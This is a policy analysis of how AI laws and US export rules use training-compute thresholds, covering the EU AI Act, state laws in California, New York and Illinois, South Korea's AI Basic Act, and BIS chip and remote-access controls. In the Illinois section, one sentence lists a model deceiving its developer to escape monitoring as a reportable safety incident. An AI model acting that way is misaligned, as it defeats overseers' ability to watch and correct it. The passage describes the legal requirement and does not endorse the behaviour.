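BIS expected no more than 15 companies to exceed the thresholds, and possibly none. It noted that 10^26 exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". It had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Three days later, Trump told agencies to review everything they had done under the order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new administration's policy.

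### Did the chip limit lead to the training thresholds?

No public document shows that anyone derived a training threshold from the chip limit, but there is good evidence that the chip controls influenced other parts of the 2023 order and its follow-up.

The clearest case is the provision on foreign cloud customers. Sastry and colleagues trace it to earlier proposals to close a loophole in the October 2022 controls that let Chinese companies rent time on restricted chips they could not buy. Heim and Janet Egan, who co-wrote the paper, had made one of these proposals, so they were in a good position to know the idea's history but also had some interest in claiming credit for it.

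BIS's 2024 proposal also borrowed from the chip rule's technical notes. Like the TPP calculation, it counted a multiply-accumulate step as two operations and excluded the higher speeds for sparse matrices. Thea Kendler, who had presented the chip rule to exporters in October 2022, signed the proposal. But the White House had chosen 10^26 almost a year earlier, so these links show only that BIS applied familiar counting methods to a threshold it had received.

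The cluster test is weaker evidence of borrowing from the chip rule than it looks. Any definition of a large computer made of many machines needs a measure of speed and a measure of how well the machines are connected, so the drafters could have arrived at this pair without reading the chip rule. They also left out the chip rule's most distinctive feature, the bit length.

The evidence is stronger that both policies originated with the same researchers and officials. The best single document is Matheny's testimony, which included in one recommendation strong export controls on AI chips, reports on clusters and training runs under the Defense Production Act, and identity checks on cloud customers. The order adopted the reporting idea six months later under the same law. Matheny told the senators that these subjects belonged together because the most likely source of AI-designed cyberweapons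 and bioweapons was a model stolen from the United States or built with American technology and chips. Export controls and reporting requirements both addressed that danger.

Matheny and Alstott had worked on technology policy at the White House before they joined RAND, and Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had played a key role in the order. Kevin Wolf, who co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, had run export administration at the Commerce Department under President Obama, in the post that Kendler later held. Shavit also co-wrote the paper, as did Sara Hooker, who later criticized compute thresholds.

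These connections show that the people who discussed training thresholds knew the chip controls well, but not that the controls gave them the idea. Hwang's work and OpenAI's measurements date from 2018, four years before the chip limit, and by 2023 researchers routinely described models by their training compute. A regulator looking for a measure could have chosen training compute without borrowing from the chip controls.

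The published arguments for the thresholds also suggest that they were chosen for convenience. *Frontier AI Regulation* gave reasons that don't depend on export policy: compute is simple to count, known in advance and roughly proportional to a developer's wealth. Heim and Koessler later gave much the same reasons and added that outsiders such as cloud companies can verify the count. Companies with no obvious reason to copy an export rule reached similar conclusions. In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested a threshold based on capability or on resources such as compute, and Pistillo and colleagues quote Microsoft's view that a compute threshold might be "the best option on offer today".

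Convenience best explains why governments counted operations, but it doesn't explain why the American order also covered clusters and foreign cloud customers. An order concerned only with the safety of finished models would hardly need those provisions. They make more sense as the work of people already thinking about where the chips were and who could use them.

The case for any link between the EU's threshold and the chip limit is much weaker. The AI Act has no counterpart to the American cluster test, and when the Commission explained its threshold, it referred to GPT-4 and Gemini, not chips.

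## What do laws now require above a training compute threshold?

A developer whose model exceeds a legal threshold for training compute has to notify officials, test the model or publish safety plans, but does not need permission to train it. The United States lost its only national threshold when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since written the order's figure of 10^26 into state law, and South Korea has adopted it in the rules under its AI law. The European Union has begun to enforce its own threshold of 10^25.

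| Law | Threshold and what counts | Who has duties | Main duties | Who can change the number | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 floating-point operations, over all training | Any company that puts the model on the EU market | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report incidents, prevent theft | European Commission | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
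| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including fine-tuning | Developers, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Transparency reports, safety framework, incident reports | State legislature | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | Similar to California | State legislature | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
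| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California | Similar to California, plus annual audits | State legislature | Signed; duties start in 2027 and 2028 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 floating-point operations, over all training | Operators of the AI system | Risk management plan, user protection, reports to the government | Government | In force since January 2026 |

### The EU's presumption of systemic risk

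The AI Act's strictest rules for models apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". *Article 51*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, puts a model in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, unless the provider shows otherwise.

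The Commission must change the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. It does so by delegated act, a secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. The Digital Omnibus, which amended other parts of the Act in July 2026, left the threshold at 10^25.

*Article 52*, in the same European Commission edition, gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission after its model passes the threshold or the provider learns that it will. The notice may be due before training starts. Developers reserve computing power for a large run in advance, so the Commission tells them in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) to estimate the total beforehand and report it to two significant figures. If the estimate is below 10^25, they have to keep counting, because the Commission treats all the provider's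 later work on a model as part of the same model, even after release. For example, if a provider uses 9 × 10^24 operations for pre-training and another 1.5 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, the total is 1.05 × 10^25 and the model crosses the threshold during reinforcement learning.

A provider can try to rebut the presumption when it sends the notice. It must show that the model does not match the most advanced ones, for example with actual or forecast benchmark results. The European Commission puts the burden of proof on the provider and does not accept the argument that safeguards have made a powerful model safe. The duties apply while the Commission considers the case. If it accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

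This procedure makes the fixed threshold more flexible. The Commission says that "the most advanced models" does not mean a fixed level of capabilities, so the standard can change over time. When the leading developers train with more than 10^26 operations, a provider whose model took 1.2 × 10^25 can fairly argue that its model is no longer among the most advanced. The Commission also considers how far a model exceeds the threshold. But each provider has to make this case for its own model, and every provider with a model above 10^25 still has to send a notice until the Commission amends the threshold.

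The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Act's *Annex XIII* lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data, the types of input and output, and the training compute, which officials may infer from cost, time or energy use. Under *Recital 111*, the decision should rest on an overall assessment, so a developer cannot be sure of avoiding the duties by stopping at 9.9 × 10^24. After designation, the provider can ask for a reassessment every six months if it has new reasons.

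Once the Commission has classified a model, the provider must test it, including by red-teaming. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that fines became possible a year later, and that models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

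### A lower number, and a rule for people who modify models

The Act defines a general-purpose model by its ability to do many different tasks competently, which is hard to check. In its guidelines, the European Commission therefore adds a second, much lower figure, treating a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Providers of these models have lighter duties, such as documenting the model, adopting a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data.

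This is only an indicator. A chess program trained with 10^24 operations does not meet it because the program generates none of these things. A speech transcription model trained with the same amount of compute meets both conditions but still isn't a general-purpose model, because it can only transcribe. A model trained with fewer than 10^23 operations can qualify if it is unusually versatile.

The Commission chose 10^23 operations as typical of a model with one billion parameters trained on a large amount of data. That is about 17 trillion tokens, using the common approximation of six operations per parameter per token. In its consultation, the Commission had proposed a different figure, based partly on models below 10^23. It dropped those examples because academics and non-profits had trained the models purely for research. The Commission therefore used reference models to set this threshold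 too. The threshold applies to far smaller companies than the main one does, because a training run of that size costs only about $70,000.

Many companies build on models that others have trained. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For a model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, that means more than 10^25. Fine-tuning usually takes far less, so very few modifiers would become providers. The European Commission also requires those that do to document only the changes they made and the new data they used.

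The rule is stricter when the original developer keeps its compute secret. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the threshold for modifying a model with systemic risk is then a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. If the original model took 10^26 operations, a company that added 4 × 10^24 would become a provider, even though it added just 4% of the original compute.

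### California, New York and Illinois

California nearly adopted a threshold in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill that would have regulated models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, arguing among other things that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous. Exactly a year later he approved the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), which also uses 10^26 operations. His objection applies equally to the new law, but its requirements are lighter. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that a policy report stressing transparency and reporting encouraged the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, to take this approach.

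California requires every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish a transparency report that includes the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions. The EU requires similar disclosures, but to regulators rather than the public (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). In California, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and report the results of its assessments. A risk is catastrophic if the model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

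New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally had a different second test. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes the original version as requiring both 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs, the same pair as in SB 1047. As computing gets cheaper, a model needs more operations to meet a cost test like this. At Heim and Koessler's price of $70 million for 10^26 operations, a model that costs $100 million takes about 1.4 × 10^26. If the price halves, the effective threshold doubles to nearly 2.9 × 10^26 without any vote in the legislature.

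Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendment, signed on 27 March 2026, brought the Act close to California's law. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amended Act defines a large developer by revenue. Unlike California, New York has a dedicated regulator. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* reports that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the Act, and the department can write detailed rules.

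A revenue test does not loosen as computing gets cheaper, and it indicates reasonably well which companies can afford lawyers and auditors. But it is a poor guide to danger, because a start-up that has raised billions from investors and sells almost nothing could train the world's most capable model and still owe only the basic duties. The test also lags, because it uses revenue from the previous calendar year.

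Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. An earlier, engrossed version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, copies the two tests and requires large developers to undergo an annual audit by an outside party with no financial interest in the company. The audit checks whether the developer has followed the bill's safety and transparency requirements, and the developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days.

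The Illinois bill also covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from these models. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk is materially higher. Most of the duties, including the audits, start on 1 January 2028, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

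The Illinois definition is less carefully drafted on fine-tuning than the EU guidelines. It counts the compute from the original training run plus any later changes "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". On a literal reading, a small company that downloads a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and briefly fine-tunes it becomes a frontier developer, because the original run counts towards its total. The revenue test would exempt the company from the safety framework and the audit, but not from the transparency report. A one-third rule like the EU's would remove the problem.

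The three laws apply to any company whose models are available to users in those states, so they affect most leading developers wherever they are based. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill and published a governance framework to match all three laws, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*.

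### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), the science ministry's accompanying decree defines "high-performance AI" as systems trained with at least 10^26 cumulative floating-point operations. Their operators may have to draw up a risk management plan and protect users throughout the system's life. When the ministry chose this threshold, it took into account the same figure in Biden's executive order, which is no longer in force.

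Compute may not be the only test, since Baker Botts describes a draft notice under the Act that combined 10^26 with risk-based criteria. Because the threshold is in secondary rules, the government can change it without a new act of parliament.

*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that Korean officials called these safety obligations a world first. The EU's had already applied for almost six months, though South Korea may be the first single country to impose them. IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* puts the maximum fine at 30 million won, roughly $20,000, for offences such as ignoring an order to stop or correct a violation. A fine of that size hardly matters to a company that can afford a run of 10^26 operations, so the law depends on the company's concern for its reputation and on the orders themselves.

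### Could Congress replace the state laws?

Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by 2 December 2026, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). The Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI themselves. In December 2025, an executive order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" AI laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order. The president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, and *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) notes that none of the main federal attempts to override state AI laws so far has been a statute.

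Political pressure has worked better. Utah's HB 286 had the same two tests as California's law, 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and passed a House committee without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the White House told the state Senate's leader it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate. The administration has avoided setting a compute threshold itself. Mondaq notes that a recent Trump order creating a voluntary scheme for frontier models lets the director of the National Security Agency decide how much training compute brings a model into the scheme.

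The main bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, also sets its threshold at 10^26. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The federal duties would cover only developers above the threshold, while the ban on state duties refers to AI developers in general. If courts read the ban broadly, a developer just below 10^26 could have no such duties under new state laws or the federal law.

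In November, Trahan proposed a federal minimum instead, so that stricter state laws would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Any bill the present Congress has not passed will lapse in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers.

### Duties above one number, a licence above the other

An exporter that wants to send a restricted chip to China must apply for a license and wait for a decision, and officials start from a presumption of denial for chips faster than the H200 class. By contrast, a developer that exceeds 10^25 or 10^26 operations can keep training while it prepares its paperwork. The European Commission can later ask a provider to restrict or recall a model, and the Korean minister can order a company to stop a violation, but neither has to approve the model first.

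An Illinois filing requirement comes closest to a licence in these laws. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid a fee. The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. The Illinois General Assembly text sets no safety standard for filing, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. American officials have tied an actual licence requirement to total training compute only once, in the AI Diffusion Rule's control on exporting model weights, and they never enforced it.

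Licensing also gives officials discretion that a reporting duty does not. The A100 still needs a licence for China, but the chance of getting one improved in January 2026. According to Lau and colleagues, licensing records that a House committee chair released in November show that the Commerce Department had used this discretion to approve nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026. The total included 150,000 for Tencent, twice the per-company limit reported at the time. Under the state AI laws, the basic duties apply once a developer exceeds 10^26 operations, whatever officials think of the company.

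Lawmakers may have chosen their thresholds much less precisely than BIS chose its chip limits because mistakes have smaller consequences. A chip limit set slightly too low shuts a manufacturer out of a market worth billions of dollars, while a training threshold set too low makes a developer write reports it might otherwise have skipped. For the same reason, developers have less to gain from stopping just short of 10^26 operations than Nvidia had from designing the H20 to fit the export rules.

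U.S. penalties for ignoring these duties are modest. The Illinois bill caps the fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a first fine would be at most 0.2% of that revenue.

Whether the chip limit applies depends on where the chip is going and, since 2023, on where the buyer's parent company is based, whereas the training thresholds apply regardless of the developer's nationality. A Chinese company that offers a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations in the EU has the same duties as an American or French one, even if it used chips that the United States had tried to keep out of China.

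## How have export rules counted compute across data centres, countries and models?

Buyers can get around a limit on single chips by using more chips that fall below the limit or by renting restricted ones abroad. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to close this gap by summing total processing performance (TPP), its measure of one chip's speed, over all the chips in an order, a data centre or a country. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 1,000 of them have an "aggregate TPP" of about 15.8 million.

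Unlike the computer limits of the 1990s, aggregate TPP counts every chip's performance in full, even if the links between chips are slow. But it lets officials add up different types of chip. A total of 10 million TPP is about 2,000 A100s, 630 H100s or 280 B200s, whereas a limit on the number of chips would allow more computing power with each new generation.

Aggregate TPP also converts easily into training compute. At 16 bits and 40% utilisation, every million TPP performs 2.5 × 10^16 operations per second, or about 2.2 × 10^21 a day. The conversion is less reliable for some new chips. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts Nvidia's B300 at about 54,000 TPP, 50% more than the B200. But the B300 reaches that score only with 4-bit numbers, and at 16 bits it is no faster than the B200. A 16-bit training run on B300s would therefore take 50% longer than the formula suggests.

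### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, came out in the last week of the Biden administration. It required a licence to export restricted chips to any country, but relaxed this requirement for some destinations. Companies based in the United States or 18 partner countries, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could import chips into those countries without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain conditions. For China and other countries under a US arms embargo, officials would still refuse licences by default. The bureau limited the total computing power that could be exported to each of nearly all the remaining countries, including India, Brazil, Switzerland and more than half of the EU's members.

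The table gives the main totals. The times assume that all the chips work on one training run.

| What the total covered | Aggregate TPP | Equivalent in H100s | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One buyer's exempt purchases in a calendar year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 4.7 years |
| Licensed chips in one country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 | 59 days |
| One approved company's chips in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 | 73 days |
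| The same, early 2026 | 1,899 million | 120,000 | 24 days |
| The same, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 | 9 days |

BIS wrote these totals in TPP, but they all correspond to round numbers of H100s, so the H100 was probably the reference product.

Officials would presume approval of licences for a country until its total reached 790 million TPP, and after that they would refuse them. The limit applied to everything a country had installed by the end of 2027, not to each year's imports, and chips that broke or left the country stopped counting towards it. BIS could double the allocation for a government that promised to protect the chips. Otherwise, large countries such as India had the same allocation as small ones such as Iceland.

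A country's total compute could still go far above its allocation of 790 million. Data-centre companies that passed a security review became "validated end users", whose separate allocations did not count against the country's. Several could operate in the same country. BIS apparently did not count exempt purchases either, because it planned to track the allocation by adding up the chips it had licensed. If so, 30 small buyers could have imported more in one year than their country's allocation for all three years. The allocation was partly meant to push large buyers into the validated end user programme.

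BIS said the validated companies' totals were meant to stay about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster needed to train the most advanced models, which is why they grew eightfold between 2025 and 2027. In 2022 Jake Sullivan had rejected this kind of relative lead as a policy for foundational technologies. BIS applied it to countries that were mostly not adversaries, and published the schedule in advance.

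For cloud companies based in the United States or the partner countries, BIS set limits as shares of each company's AI computing power instead of fixed totals. A company with worldwide approval could install no more than 25% of its computing power outside those countries, and no more than 7% in any single country outside them. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. These limits scale with a company's total, so BIS would not have needed to forecast the size of future clusters.

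BIS wanted the country allocation to allow any model "short of the frontier", but it was large enough that a buyer who put all of it into one cluster could have reached 10^26 operations in 59 days. Four months before issuing the rule, BIS had noted that all or virtually all models in use were below 10^26 operations. It presumably expected the frontier to be much higher by 2027. A model trained this way would also have come under the rule's controls on model weights.

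### The control on model weights

The AI Diffusion Rule created an entry on the control list, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. A closed model is one whose weights the developer has not published. BIS reasoned that a thief who copies the weights gets the whole model, can strip out its safeguards more easily, and can send it anywhere.

Exporting such weights required a licence, with a presumption of denial outside the partner countries. Companies based in the partner countries, including American ones, could, under an exception, store their models almost anywhere except China and the other embargoed countries if they met security conditions. Foreign customers could still use the models over the internet.

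BIS called training compute "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. It chose 10^26 for two reasons. Models below that level were already stored around the world and available from foreign developers, so controlling them would not work, an argument Goodman and colleagues had made about computers in 1995. Government experts also agreed that the next generation of models, at 10^26, would make dangerous activities significantly easier.

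BIS took that argument further by letting the threshold rise as open-weight models improved, since people have little reason to steal a closed model if they can download the weights of a better one for free. The entry excluded any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best open-weight model on a combination of widely used benchmarks.

Suppose a company publishes a model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations, and a skilled developer of closed models could match it with 3 × 10^26. The threshold would then rise to 3 × 10^26, and companies could export closed models below that level without a licence. Exporters could classify their own models, with guidance from the Department of Energy and the government's AI Safety Institute, or ask BIS to do it. The rule did not specify whose algorithms to assume when calculating the 3 × 10^26, so two developers acting in good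 faith could reach quite different answers.

BIS wanted to stop controlling models that were no longer scarce, so its threshold could rise. It could never fall below 10^26, however much algorithms improved. In 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung and colleagues, had suggested the opposite adjustment, lowering the threshold as models did more with the same compute, to keep finding dangerous models.

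Published models were exempt at any size, and modified versions of them were exempt within limits. A company could add up to 2 × 10^25 operations, or 25% of the operations needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher. If matching that model took 3 × 10^26 operations, the limit would be 7.5 × 10^25, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

BIS linked the chip limit to the training threshold most clearly when it claimed authority over foreign models. It used the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with American technology, and treated a data centre as a factory and the trained weights as its product. If a company in Brazil trained a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations on chips that reached the levels in ECCN 3A090, the American control would apply to the weights. Buyers in the partner countries also had to certify that they would not rent outsiders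 enough computing power to train such a model. The chip limit and the weight control still counted compute differently, because only the chip measure, TPP, takes bit length into account.

### A rule that BIS never enforced

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. That month, BIS said it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement officers to ignore it in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that industry and allied governments had both protested against the rule.

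In a January 2025 statement, Nvidia vice-president Ned Finkle had said the rule would do nothing for American security and would restrict technology already found in ordinary gaming PCs. The complaint about gaming PCs was exaggerated, because BIS had extended to almost every country its exemption for chips not designed or marketed for data centres. Nvidia had a stronger case on the rule's breadth, because a company in Poland or Switzerland that wanted a large cluster would have needed American permission for the first time.

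The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, and companies were unsure which parts still applied. BIS formally removed most of it on 19 November 2026, including the country allocations, the exemption for small orders and the control on model weights. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept two parts, an exception for companies that manufacture chips and servers and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. The United States no longer has an export control based on training compute.

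### The Remote Access Rule

While the status of the Diffusion Rule was unresolved, Chinese companies rented chips they could not buy. The National Law Review reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American AI chips, and data centres there sold computing time to customers in China.

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule known as the Remote Access Rule, replaced the Diffusion Rule the day BIS removed it. It requires a licence to supply restricted chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the centre gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. Officials review applications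 case by case.

12 million TPP is about 750 H100s or 330 B200s. At 16 bits and 40% utilisation, chips with that total would take:

- about 4 days to reach 10^23 operations, the European Commission's indicator of a general-purpose model
- about 13 months to reach 10^25, the EU's threshold for systemic risk
- about 10.6 years to reach 10^26, the threshold in the American state laws

A Chinese company that stays under the limit can therefore train a small language model in a few days, but it cannot train a model near the frontier soon enough to be useful. The limit is less than a hundredth of the 10^20 operations per second at which Biden's 2023 order required companies to report a cluster.

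BIS says the control is meant to keep Chinese companies from using chips abroad at a level of computing power that can train or run advanced models. That aim would justify many different numbers, and the National Law Review points out that BIS does not translate its figure into hardware. The figure of 12 million TPP equals exactly 2,500 chips at the 4,800 limit, or 750 H100s if the H100's TPP is rounded to 16,000, but either match could be a coincidence. The figure may be so low partly because the control also covers running models, and a cluster far too small for frontier training can still serve many users.

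Lawyers have compared the figure with the Diffusion Rule's exemption of 26.9 million. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the new threshold "notably low" and expects it to affect more companies. But the two numbers apply to different customers, because the old exemption was never open to companies with a Chinese parent. Exporting even a single data-centre H100 to China still requires a licence, so the new rule is more lenient about renting chips than about buying them.

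### What counts towards 12 million

A data centre's operator has to add up the access it gives to all the listed companies. If two Chinese customers rent 400 H100s each from the same centre, their combined 12.7 million TPP is over the limit. The total also covers "linked data centres", which are connected physically or digitally and share work as a single system, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting one cluster between two buildings. A Chinese company could still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected centres without any of them reaching the limit, but it could not easily use all 7,000 for one training run without linking the centres.

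The rule limits a rate of computing, so on a literal reading the length of the rental does not matter. A Chinese company that rents 10,000 H100s for a week has access to 158 million TPP, 13 times the limit, and performs about 2.4 × 10^24 operations. If it instead rents 750 H100s for a year, it stays within the limit but performs almost four times as many operations.

A supplier has to find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns or controls them. If the centre cannot or will not say, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. Indirect access also counts. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that a data centre may need to ask whether a customer from, say, Singapore is training a model for a Chinese company.

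The control also applies to chips already installed. If a data centre begins to give Chinese customers more than 12 million TPP, its owner or operator needs a licence for the change of use. Centres that were already above the limit on 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

BIS added a separate licence requirement for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. It depends on each chip's specifications and has no minimum total. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments every month.

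### The exception for recommender systems

A data centre may exceed 12 million TPP without a licence if it uses its computing power only for "commercial recommender systems" and the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. These systems rank, filter or suggest products and content, such as the next video in a social media feed. WilmerHale notes that the definition excludes any system designed or used to generate new content. BIS says recommender systems do not pose the same threat to national security.

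The exception depends on what the customer does with the chips, which is hard to check from outside because the same chips can switch from ranking videos to training a language model within a day. The exception could also cover a large share of the market. The newsletter ChinaTalk (2026) reports that DayOne, which runs the two largest data centres in the Malaysian state of Johor, gets 69% of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform, probably ByteDance. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official who opposed the H200 sales, told ChinaTalk that a broad reading would create "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through".

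### Can BIS regulate rented computing power?

BIS had long told cloud companies that its export rules did not cover selling computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it authority over remote access. According to *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026), an Associated Press report in ETV Bharat, the bill's sponsor, Representative Michael Lawler, told Congress that existing controls on physical exports did not apply to the cloud. The House passed the bill, but it has not become law. WilmerHale therefore doubts that BIS has authority for all of the new rule.

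BIS avoids part of the problem by regulating the chips rather than the service. Governments have long restricted exports because of what the buyer will do with the goods, so the requirement for new shipments has a fairly strong legal basis. The basis is weaker for chips already in a foreign data centre, because those chips don't move. BIS says that a change to a prohibited use counts as a "transfer (in-country)", which its regulations already define to include a change in how someone uses an item. The law firm WilmerHale says the rule does not identify which prohibition the 90-day licences would lift.

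BIS also says that much of this renting was already illegal. Since October 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips anywhere "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now interprets this phrase to include any data centre where such an entity remotely uses more than half of the computing power, and it wants companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past deployments contestable. They are also hard to reconcile with BIS's support for a bill that would have given it this power.

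Data centres now have to pass both tests, and a centre can pass one while failing the other. A centre with 1,000 H100s that rents 600 to a Chinese company provides 9.5 million TPP, which is under the 12 million limit, but the company is its main user. A centre with 100,000 H100s that rents 1,000 to the same company exceeds the limit with 1% of its capacity. Earlier in November, Nvidia had told data-centre operators that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. That roughly matches BIS's reading of the 2023 rule. It does little to keep a centre under the new limit, since the larger centre could follow it while renting 49,000 H100s to Chinese customers, about 65 times the amount that requires a licence.

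The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) had warned in May that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to rent from American ones. The Remote Access Security Act would cover both foreign and American data centres.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may not enforce the rule enthusiastically. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. In *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written.

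### How much compute does China rent abroad?

ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips abroad made up about a fifth of China's AI computing power in November 2026, and about a third of the computing power that can train the most advanced models. The second share is larger because rented chips tend to be in larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. That third is equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s, or 19 billion TPP. This is about 1,600 times the new limit and 24 times the Diffusion Rule's allocation for a whole country. If someone could use all of it for one training run, the run would reach 10^26 operations in two and a half days.

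ChinaTalk calls its numbers "illustrative, not gospel", and they have already changed considerably. In April its model put the rented share at more than a third of all Chinese compute. A post from May, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gave a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents, with the lower figure more likely if press reports were accurate. The upper figure is so high because it starts from all the cloud computing power that American AI laboratories are not known to rent. Nobody outside the cloud providers can count the rentals directly. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites this uncertainty as a reason to make providers identify their customers. The new rule should produce some of that information even if BIS grants most of the licences.

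The known sites are at least few enough to watch. Three data centres in Johor hold about 94% of the overseas capacity that the research group Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. Some of the business was shrinking before the rule came out. In early November Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after American officials raised concerns.

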